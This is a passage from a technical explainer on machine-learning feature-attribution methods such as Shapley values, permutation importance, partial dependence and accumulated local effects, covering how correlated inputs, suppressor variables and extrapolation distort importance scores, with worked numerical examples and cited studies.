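The calculation needs a number v(S) for every subset S of the inputs. It stands for the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. With no inputs known, v is the model's average prediction, and with all of them known it is f(x). In the farm example, the analyst can fill in an unknown input with each recorded value in turn and average the outputs. For field A this gives:

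| Known inputs, S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| fertiliser | 1 |
| rain | 0 |
| both | 2 |

If the analyst learns about fertiliser first, the prediction rises from 0 to 1, and learning about rain then raises it to 2, so each contributes 1. In the opposite order, rain contributes 0 and fertiliser contributes 2. The Shapley value is the average contribution over all orders, which is 1.5 for fertiliser and 0.5 for rain.

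With d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The second bracket is what input i adds once the inputs in S are known. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are only two subsets to consider, and each has a weight of ½.

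Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to this use of Shapley values. Among methods that write a prediction as a base value plus one score per input, they proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

- The base value and the scores add up to the prediction.
- An input that is missing gets a score of 0.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

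Their proof takes v as given, so the scores still depend on how the analyst fills in the unknown inputs.

Even with uncorrelated inputs, a Shapley value can mislead someone who wants to know what a change would do. For field B, fertiliser gets 0.5 and rain gets −0.5. With less fertiliser, the prediction for field B would have stayed at 0, but a farmer might conclude from the score that it would have fallen. Fertiliser gets credit because, in one of the two orders, the analyst learns about it before learning that the season was dry. This cannot happen in a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, where each score is the coefficient times the input's distance from its average, as Lundberg and Lee note.

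Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for field A, but Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which they differ. The model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). The first input, x1, is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the case, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

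An exact calculation needs v for 2ᵈ subsets, which is over a million for 20 inputs. Analysts usually estimate the values from a sample of subsets, or use a faster exact algorithm that works only for models built from decision trees. *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025), which predicts an electronic property of materials, samples up to 100 subsets for each prediction. It then averages the absolute scores over all cases to get one score per input for the whole model. In the farm example, this averaging gives 1 for fertiliser and 0.5 for rain. Without absolute values, both inputs would score 0 because positive and negative scores cancel.

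Unlike permutation importance, this whole-model score does not use the true outcomes. Replacing the recorded yields with random numbers would reduce permutation importance to about zero but leave the Shapley values unchanged. A model that has learned a useless pattern can therefore have high Shapley values for inputs that do not improve its accuracy.

### Why the scores differ

The methods disagree on the farm mainly because they count different shares of the interaction. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show this with a larger model whose inputs are independent and average 0:

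f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3.

If the terms of a model that contain x1 are x1, x1·x2 and x1·x2·x3, partial dependence counts only the first, which is the effect of x1 alone. The Shapley value adds half of x1·x2 and a third of x1·x2·x3, because it divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Occlusion adds both interactions in full. Permutation importance also counts them in full, but measures their effect on the error.

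These shares can determine whether a score is positive or negative. Fumagalli and colleagues explained how a language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative effect when they considered it alone, yet its Shapley value was positive because it made the rating more favourable in combination with "bad" or "enjoyable".

We can now compare the farm results. Scores that explain a single case are for field A. For methods that produce a curve, the score is the change in the curve from −1 to 1.

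| Method | Concerns | What the analyst needs | Unit | Fertiliser | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | whole model | model runs, true outcomes | squared t/ha | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Partial dependence | whole model | model runs, records | t/ha | 2 | 0 |
| ICE curve | one case | model runs | t/ha | 4 | 2 |
| Occlusion, replacement 0 | one case | model runs | t/ha | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient | one case | slope of the model | t/ha per unit of input | 2 | 1 |
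| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | one case | slope of the model | t/ha | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | one case | model runs, records | t/ha | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A reader could therefore conclude from the partial dependence curve that rain has no effect on this model's predictions, and from the permutation scores that it matters half as much as fertiliser. Both calculations are correct, because rain makes a large difference to each field's prediction but none to the average prediction.

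### What it means for an input to be absent

Most of these methods compare the model's output with and without a given input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify 26 methods that work this way, including occlusion, permutation importance, SHAP and LIME. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing situations with and without it. They define each method by how it removes inputs, which behaviour of the model it examines (such as its prediction or its error), and how it summarises the results.

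Most models cannot run with a value missing, so an analyst who removes an input has to put something in its place. A fixed value, such as 0 or a black patch, takes the least computation, because each comparison then needs only one run of the model. Gradient methods avoid removal by changing the input very slightly, but integrated gradients still needs a baseline.

Instead of a fixed value, the analyst can use many values and average the outputs. *Marginal replacement* draws them from the records without regard to the inputs that stay:

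v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where x_S are the known values for the case and X_rest are values of the other inputs from a randomly chosen record. Shuffling an input does this, and so does the averaging in partial dependence. *Conditional replacement* draws only values that are plausible given the inputs that stay:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

which is the average prediction among cases that share the known values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with this second formula, but for practical calculation they often assume that the inputs are independent and use the first.

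Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two formulas agree when the inputs are independent. The formulas agree in the farm example because knowing how much fertiliser a field received does not help predict the rain. They differ for the two correlated inputs from the earlier example. Suppose an analyst explains f_b = x1 + x2 for a case with x1 = 1 and treats x2 as absent. Marginal replacement fills in values of x2 that average 0, so v is 1. Conditional replacement fills in values that usually accompany x1 = 1, which average 0.9, so v is 1.9.

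## What correlated inputs do to the fitted model

Correlated inputs cause problems even before an analyst computes any attribution, because they affect which model training produces. Suppose an employer wants to predict salaries from age and years of experience. To separate the two inputs' contributions, a training algorithm needs records of people of the same age with different experience, or people with the same experience and different ages. If there are few such records, a model that relies mostly on age and one that relies mostly on experience will make similar predictions for nearly everyone.

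Multicollinearity can also arise when some pairs of inputs correlate only weakly, because it depends on how well all the other inputs together predict one of them. For example, if a household's income equals its spending plus its saving, any two of these figures determine the third exactly, even if spending and saving are only weakly correlated.

### Why the weights are uncertain

In the running example, y = 2·x1 + noise, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Take any linear model b1·x1 + b2·x2. Its mean squared error exceeds that of the true equation by

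0.95·(b1 + b2 − 2)² + 0.05·(b1 − b2 − 2)².

The first term depends on the sum of the weights and the second on their difference. A sum that is wrong by 1 adds 0.95 to the error, while a difference that is wrong by 1 adds 0.05. The model f_b = x1 + x2 has the right sum, but its difference is wrong by 2, so its extra error is 0.05 × 2² = 0.2. The predictions of f_a = 2·x1 and f_b differ by x1 − x2, which also has a variance of 0.2. This is small compared with the variance of f_a's predictions, which is 4.

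When x1 and x2 rise together, the prediction depends on b1 + b2. The split of that sum between the two weights affects the prediction only when the inputs diverge, and in these records they never diverge much.

With a limited number of records, the fitted weights also vary from sample to sample. For ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error, the variance of the weight on input j is about

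σ² / (n·Var(xⱼ)) × 1/(1 − Rⱼ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of records, and Rⱼ² is the share of the variance of xⱼ that a linear model can predict from the other inputs. The last factor, 1/(1 − Rⱼ²), is the *variance inflation factor*. With two inputs, R² is their squared correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and at 0.99 it is about 50. In other words, 100 records with a correlation of 0.9 determine b1 about as precisely as 19 records with uncorrelated inputs would. At 0.99, they are worth about two.

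The table assumes 100 records and a noise variance of 16, so noise accounts for four fifths of the variance of y. The true value is 2 for both b1 and b1 + b2, and the standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and that value.

| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of b1 | Standard error of b1 + b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
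| 0.99 | 50 | 2.8 | 0.40 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a fitted weight of 1 for x1, as in f_b, is a little more than one standard error from the true weight. At 0.99, the weight comes out negative in about one sample in four, so a reader would conclude that raising x1 lowers the prediction. But the sum of the weights becomes slightly more precise as the correlation rises, so the model can predict well on new records if the inputs still move together in them.

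Analysts often respond to a high variance inflation factor by dropping one of the inputs. If they drop x2, the weight on x1 will be about right. If they drop x1, they get a model close to 1.8·x2, and the weight has a standard error of about 0.4. The inflation factor is now 1 and the weight looks precise, but changing x2 in the real world would still not change y. Collecting more records helps, especially records in which the inputs do not move together.

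### Accurate models with different importances

Models that differ little in accuracy can differ a lot in the importance of their inputs. Suppose an analyst shuffles an input with weight β and variance 1, and records how much each prediction changes. The change is β times the difference between two unrelated values of the input, so its mean square is 2β². The table gives this importance score for f_a, f_b and two other models, with the same noise as before.

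| Model | Mean squared error | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_a = 2·x1 | 16.0 | 8 | 0 |
| f_b = x1 + x2 | 16.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.8·x2 | 16.8 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 4·x1 − 2·x2 | 16.8 | 32 | 8 |

The models' errors are within 5 per cent of one another, yet the importance of x1 ranges from 0 to 32. In the last model, x2 has a negative weight, although x2 rises and falls with y in the records.

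Permutation importance, which measures the rise in error instead of the change in prediction, does not remove the disagreement. Fisher and colleagues prove that for a linear model and squared error, the rise after shuffling x1 is

2·b1·[Cov(y, x1) − b2·Cov(x1, x2)],

where Cov, the covariance, is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. For f_b this gives 2.2 for x1 and, with the inputs exchanged, 1.8 for x2. For f_a it gives 8 and 0, as before.

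Fisher and colleagues call the collection of all models that predict nearly as well as some reference model a *Rashomon set*. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The set contains every model f in a chosen class for which

E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε,

where f_ref is the reference model and ε is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate. They propose reporting the lowest and highest importance that any model in the set gives to an input, and call this range *model class reliance*. They use the ratio form of permutation importance, in which 1 means no reliance.

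When the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, linear models with at most 10 per cent more error than f_a have a reliance on x1 that ranges from about 1 to about 3.5. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the same tolerance would give a range of about 1.2 to 1.7, and an analyst could conclude that every good model relies on x1. That conclusion is false at a correlation of 0.9, because the model 1.8·x2 doesn't use x1 and its error is still within the tolerance.

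A range can still be informative in real data. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect it, so they analysed a flexible class of models that predict its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among models within their tolerance, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role and matter less than the other three inputs.

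This conclusion requires some model in their class to rely on these inputs as much as COMPAS does. Allowing for sampling error widens the ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly. A low score for race does not rule out indirect effects. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions for minor offences may stand in for race where the police arrest some groups disproportionately.

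A separate range for each input's importance doesn't show how the inputs trade off. In the table above, a model that doesn't rely on x1 has to rely on x2. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) therefore represents each good model as one point, with a coordinate for its reliance on each input. The resulting cloud can show which combinations of importances allow good predictions.

More flexible model classes contain more good models. A decision tree, for example, could use x1 for some cases and x2 for others, which no linear model can do. Finding the whole range of good models also becomes harder. Fisher and colleagues give practical procedures for linear and some nonlinear models, but leave the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

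### Penalties and random seeds

When different models fit the records almost equally well, other parts of the training procedure have more influence on which one training produces. One of these is *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that analysts add to the loss to prevent a model from fitting noise.

Ridge regression adds λ·(b1² + b2²) to the mean squared error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 4λ for f_a and 2λ for f_b, so dividing the weight between the inputs lowers it. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, the best weights in the running example are 1.45 for x1 and 0.45 for x2. The penalty reduces their sum by 5 per cent, from 2 to 1.9, but halves their difference, from 2 to 1. The true effect of x2 is zero, so its weight of 0.45 comes from the analyst's choice of λ.

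Lasso regression penalises |b1| + |b2|, which is 2 for both f_a and f_b, so the penalty does not favour equal weights. With unlimited data, lasso would correctly drop x2 in this example. But a strong penalty keeps only the input that correlates more strongly with y in the sample. With 100 records and a noise variance of 16, that input is x2 in about one sample in seven. A reader would then see a model with x2 as its only input and no sign that x1 had been a candidate.

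The same records and settings can produce different models, because many training algorithms use random numbers generated from a starting number called the *seed*. Gradient boosting, for example, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, chance can determine which one the first tree uses. Once that tree has accounted for most of what the two inputs have in common, the other input adds little.

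Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive how large this imbalance can become in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Under simplified assumptions about boosting, the input that the algorithm picks first receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of an equally useful partner, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the ratio is 5.3, the same as the variance inflation factor for two inputs. They had to adjust the formula to match their experiments. For lasso the ratio is infinite, because the partner gets no weight. In a random forest, where the trees do not build on one another, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

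Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable importance rankings in 68 per cent of them. They think the true share is probably higher, because their survey had little statistical power to detect milder instability. The 68 per cent is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how often the top input in a typical ranking would change. To illustrate the instability, they describe a hypothetical lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which they say typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85. Across 20 training runs, the main reason for refusing an applicant could be income about half the time and the debt ratio the other half.

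The title of Caraker and colleagues' paper refers to a short proof. Suppose one seed produces a model that relies more on x1 and another produces a model that relies more on x2. A ranking that stays the same across seeds must be wrong about one of the models, unless it ranks the two features as tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend the tie. They average the scores from at least 25 training runs, which they report reduces the rate of reversals to below 1 per cent.

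The average is more stable, but it describes the training procedure, not the model that a lender used. If that model relied only on income, ranking income and the debt ratio equally would misdescribe how it refused an applicant. Averaging also doesn't identify causes. Ridge regression would give x2 a positive weight in nearly every sample from a large enough dataset, and averaging the resulting importances would reliably reproduce that mistake.

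### Inputs that cancel noise

In the cases so far, x2 was associated with the outcome, but a model can also rely heavily on an input that has no association with the outcome.

Suppose a cook wants to know how much flour is in a bowl. Let z be the weight of the flour and d the weight of the empty bowl, and suppose that the cook chooses bowls without regard to how much flour is needed. The model receives the weight of the full bowl, x1 = z + d, and the weight of the empty bowl, x2 = d, and has to predict y = z. The best model is

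f = x1 − x2,

which is always exactly right. The weight of the empty bowl tells the cook nothing about the flour on its own, yet the model gives it as large a weight as the full bowl, with the opposite sign.

We assume z and d each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation of x2 with y is 0. Shuffling x1 changes the predictions by a mean square of 4, and shuffling x2 changes them by 2, so x2 is half as important as x1. Without x2, the best linear model is ½·x1, with a mean squared error of ½. Adding x2 reduces the error to 0.

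Statisticians call x2 a *suppressor variable* because the model uses it to suppress the part of x1 that is unrelated to the outcome y. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains how an unrelated input can become useful. Both y and x2 influence x1, which makes x1 a *collider*. Once we know a collider's value, knowing one of its causes tells us something about the other. For example, if a bowl and the flour in it weigh 800 grams together, a heavier bowl must contain less flour.

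Suppressors depend on correlation among the inputs, but they cause a different problem from the one with f_a and f_b. The variance inflation factor for x1 and x2 is only 2, which few analysts would worry about. More records would not help, because they would only make it clearer that the weight on x2 should be −1.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version in which z and d enter the inputs with different strengths. Depending on these strengths, the weight on the suppressor can be positive or negative, and larger or smaller than the weight on the informative input. The paper's example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the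 patient's sex. A clinician who sees a large score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the chance of having the disease.

### A proposed test for importance scores

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use two minimal examples to argue that popular attribution methods do not support the conclusions people draw from them.

In the first example, the outcome Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first input, X1, is Y plus noise, and the second, X2, is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation c. For each unit of weight on X1, the best linear classifier gives X2 a weight of −c·s1/s2. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in the paper's illustration, and a correlation of 0.8, X2 has a weight of −1.01, slightly larger in magnitude than the weight on X1, even though X2 contains no information about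 Y. With c and s1 fixed, the magnitude of X2's relative weight grows without limit as s2 approaches zero.

In the second example, X1 = Y − X2, where X2 is independent of Y. This is the flour problem with a sign reversed, and the best model is X1 + X2. Its output equals Y, so it is unrelated to X2 even though X2 has a weight of 1. Haufe and colleagues think such cases cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature". In the flour problem, the prediction stays the same if the cook switches to a heavier bowl, because both measurements rise equally, but it changes if the cook copies down the wrong weight for the empty bowl. Whether the output depends on the bowl is therefore determined by whether someone changes the bowl itself or only its recorded weight.

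One proposal is that attribution methods should have a *statistical association property*, meaning that any input a method gives significant non-zero importance must be associated with the outcome. The proposal lists gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP among the methods that can fail this test. For Shapley values, the result may depend on how the analyst fills in unknown inputs. Choosing a simple model instead of a black box does not help, since both of the proposal's examples use linear models.

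Researchers often check an attribution by removing the inputs with the highest scores and seeing whether the model gets worse. They take a drop in performance as evidence that the scores were correct. This check would not reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor also makes the model worse.

Wilming and colleagues tested many methods in an earlier experiment. They generated 8 × 8-pixel images in two classes. A pattern that differed between the classes covered areas in the upper left and lower left. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, covered areas in the upper left and upper right. The model could classify the images better by using the upper right to subtract the distraction from the upper left. All pixels also contained correlated noise.

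They produced 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. They then used AUC to measure how well each method's scores separated the pixels associated with the class from the rest. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Result as the signal became stronger |
|---|---|
| LIME, permutation importance | levelled off at a median AUC of about 0.6 |
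| SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a network | moderate |
| Pattern and related methods | close to perfect |

Permutation importance gave the upper right, which contained only the distraction, much more importance than the lower left, which contained only the signal.

For a linear model, the *Pattern* method scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the flour example, it gives 1 for the full bowl and 0 for the empty one. In the running example, it gives x1 and x2 scores of 2 and 1.8 for f_a, and 1.9 each for f_b. The scores are nearly the same for both models, which is an advantage for someone interested in the data. But x2 gets a score of 1.8 for f_a even though it does not appear in that model's formula.

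The benchmark therefore tests whether methods find associations with the outcome, which is what Pattern looks for. The classifiers did use the upper right to make better predictions, so the benchmark does not show that LIME and permutation importance were wrong about the classifiers.

The association property is also a weak safeguard for anyone interested in causes. The importance of x2 in f_b satisfies it, because x2 is associated with y through its correlation with x1. Haufe and colleagues accept that the property is not sufficient, but they consider it necessary for uses such as checking models and scientific discovery. However, an input can affect an outcome without being associated with it. Suppose two switches control a staircase lamp, which is on when their positions differ, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the position of one switch does not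 help predict whether the lamp is on, but flipping either switch changes it. A method with the association property could not give importance to either switch. Such perfect balance is probably rare, but Haufe and colleagues mention the hope that attribution methods will uncover complex interactions among genes.

### Scores that are right about the model

A defender of permutation importance can reply that a suppressor's score is correct, because the model x1 − x2 relies on x2 and predicts less accurately when x2 is shuffled. Fisher and colleagues prefer the term "model reliance" to "importance" partly to make this meaning clear. They mention using it to find which inputs need precise measurement. For example, a cook who weighs flour in a bowl needs an accurate weight for the empty bowl, even though that weight is unrelated to the amount of flour.

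Wilming and colleagues agree that a suppressor influences a linear model, because its weight is not zero. The dispute is mainly about what people may infer from the score. Knowing which inputs the model uses helps an engineer who wants to know what will happen if a sensor fails. It is less useful to a biologist studying a disease, who could have trained another model that was almost as accurate and relied on different inputs.

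Haufe and colleagues argue that even someone checking a model often needs to know why it uses an input. Suppose an auditor finds a large weight on sex in the diagnostic model from the earlier example, where x1 is the marker and x2 is the part of it that depends on sex. The auditor asks the developers to remove sex. With the same variances as in the flour example, the refitted model is ½·x1. The original predictions were uncorrelated with sex, but the new ones have a correlation of 0.71 with it. The original model did use sex, but it did so to remove differences between men and women from its predictions.

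## Explanations that query the model on impossible cases

If a model is trained on adults' heights and weights, its training data probably include no one who is two metres tall and weighs 30 kg. An analyst who shuffles the weights among the records creates such people, runs the model on them and includes the results in the importance score. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model with both sex and pregnancy as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

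The model returns a number for such a record, but training only minimises the error on recorded cases and does nothing to make that number sensible. Using a model outside the range of its data is called *extrapolation*. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, call extrapolation straightforward for models with a fixed formula, such as a straight line, and challenging for models that take their shape from the data.

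In the running example, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, so they rarely differ much. If both are normally distributed, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45. They differ by more than three times that amount, or 1.35, in 0.3 per cent of the records. After an analyst shuffles x2, they differ by more than 1.35 in 34 per cent.

Suppose training produced a model f_c that returns 2·x1, except that it adds 10 whenever x1 and x2 differ by more than 2. Fewer than one record in 100,000 has such a difference, so f_c gives nearly everyone the same prediction as f_a = 2·x1 and is practically as accurate. Shuffling x2 raises that share to 16 per cent, and f_c's prediction changes by 10 in each of those records. The mean squared change is therefore about 16 for f_c and 0 for f_a. A developer could exploit this by adjusting a model's behaviour on impossible records until an audit gives reassuring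 scores.

### Simulations with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues measured the problem on artificial data, where they knew the right ranking. They generated outcomes from

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise,

with every input spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Because the inputs share one scale, the coefficients give the correct order of importance, with x1 to x5 tied. In one version all inputs were independent. In the other, x1 and x2 were strongly correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. The researchers trained random forests, neural networks with one layer of 20 units, and linear models on 2,000 records, then ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

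With independent inputs, all three types of model gave the correct order. With correlated inputs, only the linear models still did. The forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one.

The researchers then lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important of the ten inputs. They varied the correlation and used between 100 and 5,000 records. Larger datasets eliminated the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, and the average rank then never fell below 5. These results are ranks, so they don't measure how far apart the scores were. Hooker and colleagues warn that an analyst who keeps only the highest-ranked inputs could keep two nearly interchangeable inputs and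 discard a more useful one.

Linear models did well because their formula is the same everywhere. When an input is shuffled, the change in their predictions depends on that input's weight and spread, not on its correlation with the other inputs. But the permutation scores are accurate only if the weights are. Hooker and colleagues deliberately used little noise, so the weights on x1 and x2 each had a standard error of only about 0.02. In the previous section's noisier example, the standard error was 0.92 with 100 records, which is enough to make a linear model's permutation scores wrong.

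### How forests and neural networks go wrong

To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues used a simpler case, y = x1 + noise, in which x2 is irrelevant but strongly correlated with x1. They trained 100 random forests on 200 records each. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1 where there were data, but they also depended on x2 in the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low.

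This happens because a decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training records that fall into the same group as the new case. Consider a shuffled record with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.9, which has no near neighbours in the training data. A tree that splits on x1 groups it with records in which both inputs are near 0.1, and predicts about 0.1. A tree that splits on x2 groups it with records in which both are near 0.9, and predicts about 0.9. If half the trees split on x1 and half on x2, the forest predicts 0.5. Changing x2 from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore raises the prediction by 0.4, although x2 has no effect on y.

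Hooker and colleagues also trained 100 neural networks on the same kind of data and found that the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the records. This variation can make either input look important. Averaging scores over many training runs, as Caraker and colleagues recommend for unstable rankings, should reduce its effect. Averaging would not correct the forests' scores, because the forests' error tends to go in the same direction every time.

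### Partial dependence and LIME

Partial dependence also queries the model on impossible records, because the analyst sets an input to the same value in every record. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested the method on the outcome y = x1 + x2², with two inputs that were nearly equal in all 200 records. For a decision tree, the partial dependence curve was much too high at small values of x1, because it included predictions for records with a small x1 and a large x2.

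He then added some noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 per cent of the variance in cross-validation, where the theoretical limit was about 97.2 per cent, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Checking accuracy on held-out records does not reveal this problem, because those records lack the same combinations of inputs as the training data.

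Individual (ICE) curves at least show where extrapolation begins. Hooker and colleagues draw each curve as a solid line only over the values that are plausible given the case's other inputs. In an earlier version of the same work, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch caution against averaging just the solid parts. Different cases would contribute at different values of x1, so changes in the average that are due to x2 could appear to be due to x1.

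Hooker and Mentch also write that gradients and LIME avoid extrapolation because both use the model's behaviour close to real cases. This seems right for gradients, which concern only very small changes. For LIME, it depends on how the analyst creates the variations and how wide the neighbourhood is. Suppose the analyst explains a case with x1 = x2 = 0 and draws the two inputs separately, each with variance 1. With a neighbourhood width of σ = 1, about 10 per cent of the total weight falls on variations whose inputs differ by more than three times the usual standard deviation of their difference. With σ = 0.25, practically none does. But a narrow neighbourhood can make an input appear irrelevant, as with the income threshold in the bank's loan model.

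### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed *accumulated local effects* (ALE) as a replacement for partial dependence. The analyst changes a feature's value slightly in each real case, averages the resulting changes in the model's prediction, and adds up the averages.

Take an invented model that predicts a flat's monthly rent from its floor area and number of rooms. All six flats in the records have between 20 and 40 m² per room, and within that range the model returns

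10 × area + 100 × rooms.

Outside it, the model returns 700, the average rent in the records.

| Flat | Area, m² | Rooms | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1 | 350 |
| B | 35 | 1 | 450 |
| C | 45 | 2 | 650 |
| D | 55 | 2 | 750 |
| E | 65 | 3 | 950 |
| F | 75 | 3 | 1,050 |

To find the accumulated local effect of area, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Divide the range of areas into intervals, here 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80 m².
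2. Run the model twice for each flat, with the area at the lower and then the upper end of its interval, and take the difference. The number of rooms stays as it is. For flat C, the difference is f(60, 2) − f(40, 2) = 800 − 600 = 200.
3. Average the differences within each interval. Here every average is 200.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, which gives 0, 200, 400 and 600.
5. Shift the whole curve so that it averages zero over the records. This changes its height but not its shape.

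Before the shift, the height of the curve at the upper end of interval m is

ALE(z_m) = Σ_{k ≤ m} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in interval k} [f(z_k, x2ᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, x2ᵢ)],

where z_{k−1} and z_k are the ends of interval k, n_k is the number of cases in it, and x2ᵢ stands for the other inputs of case i.

| Area, m² | Partial dependence | Its change since 20 m² | Accumulated local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 567 | 0 | 0 |
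| 40 | 600 | 33 | 200 |
| 60 | 800 | 233 | 400 |
| 80 | 933 | 367 | 600 |

Partial dependence pairs each of the six flats with each of four areas. Ten of the 24 combinations, such as three rooms in 20 m², lie outside the range of the records. For these, the model returns 700 regardless of area, which flattens the partial dependence curve. The accumulated curve rises by 10 per square metre, as the model's predictions do for real flats.

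Averaging the predictions for the real flats in each interval would be a simpler way to avoid impossible flats. But those averages, 400, 700 and 1,000, rise by 300 per interval instead of 200 because larger flats also have more rooms. Taking differences between predictions for the same flat removes the effect of the rooms.

In Apley's two tests with y = x1 + x2², the accumulated curves were close to the true effects, both for the tree and for the neural networks on all 50 datasets. The method is also faster than partial dependence because it needs only two model runs per record, regardless of the number of intervals. Apley applied it to a model that used census data on 30,162 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000. A curve took about 9 seconds, compared with 9 minutes for partial dependence at 100 points. The two methods gave nearly identical curves here, so extrapolation doesn't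 always distort the result.

### Where accumulated local effects fail

The result depends on how wide the intervals are. With a single interval from 20 to 80 m², the analyst would again query the model on one-room flats of 80 m², and the curve would rise by 367, exactly as much as the partial dependence curve. Very narrow intervals avoid this but may contain too few cases for a reliable average. Apley used 500 intervals for the census data, with about 60 people in each.

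Analysts often choose intervals that contain equal numbers of records. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a framework for rule-based prediction, uses 20 of them. If an input follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the middle intervals are about 0.13 wide, but with 1,000 records the outermost are about 1.6 wide. If the input has a correlation of 0.99 with another, it varies with a standard deviation of only 0.14 once the other is known, so moving a case across an outermost interval takes it far outside the data. If one input is an exact copy of another, no interval is narrow enough to avoid creating impossible cases.

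Borgonovo and colleagues list accumulated local effects among the methods that suffer from extrapolation, but they base one of their own remedies on its design because the new points it creates stay close to real ones. Both can be true because the interval width limits extrapolation but does not eliminate it.

Interactions between inputs make the curve hard to interpret. For f = x1·x2, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the partial dependence curve is flat. The slope of f with respect to x1 is x2, which averages ρ·x1 among cases with a given x1. Adding up these average slopes gives a U-shaped curve, ½·ρ·x1² plus a constant. Apley thinks it is unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises looking at the joint effect of both inputs.

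An accumulated curve also adds up changes from different cases. In the rent example, the first rise of 200 comes from one-room flats and the last from three-room flats. The total rise of 600 is therefore not necessarily what the model would add to the rent of a one-room flat if it grew from 20 to 80 m².

### Conditional permutation importance

*Conditional permutation importance* is permutation importance with conditional instead of marginal replacement, so the new values of an input are plausible given the other inputs. One way to do this, which Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008, is to shuffle the input only among records that are similar in the others. Fisher and colleagues describe another, which works like this for weight:

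1. Predict each person's weight from the other inputs, such as height.
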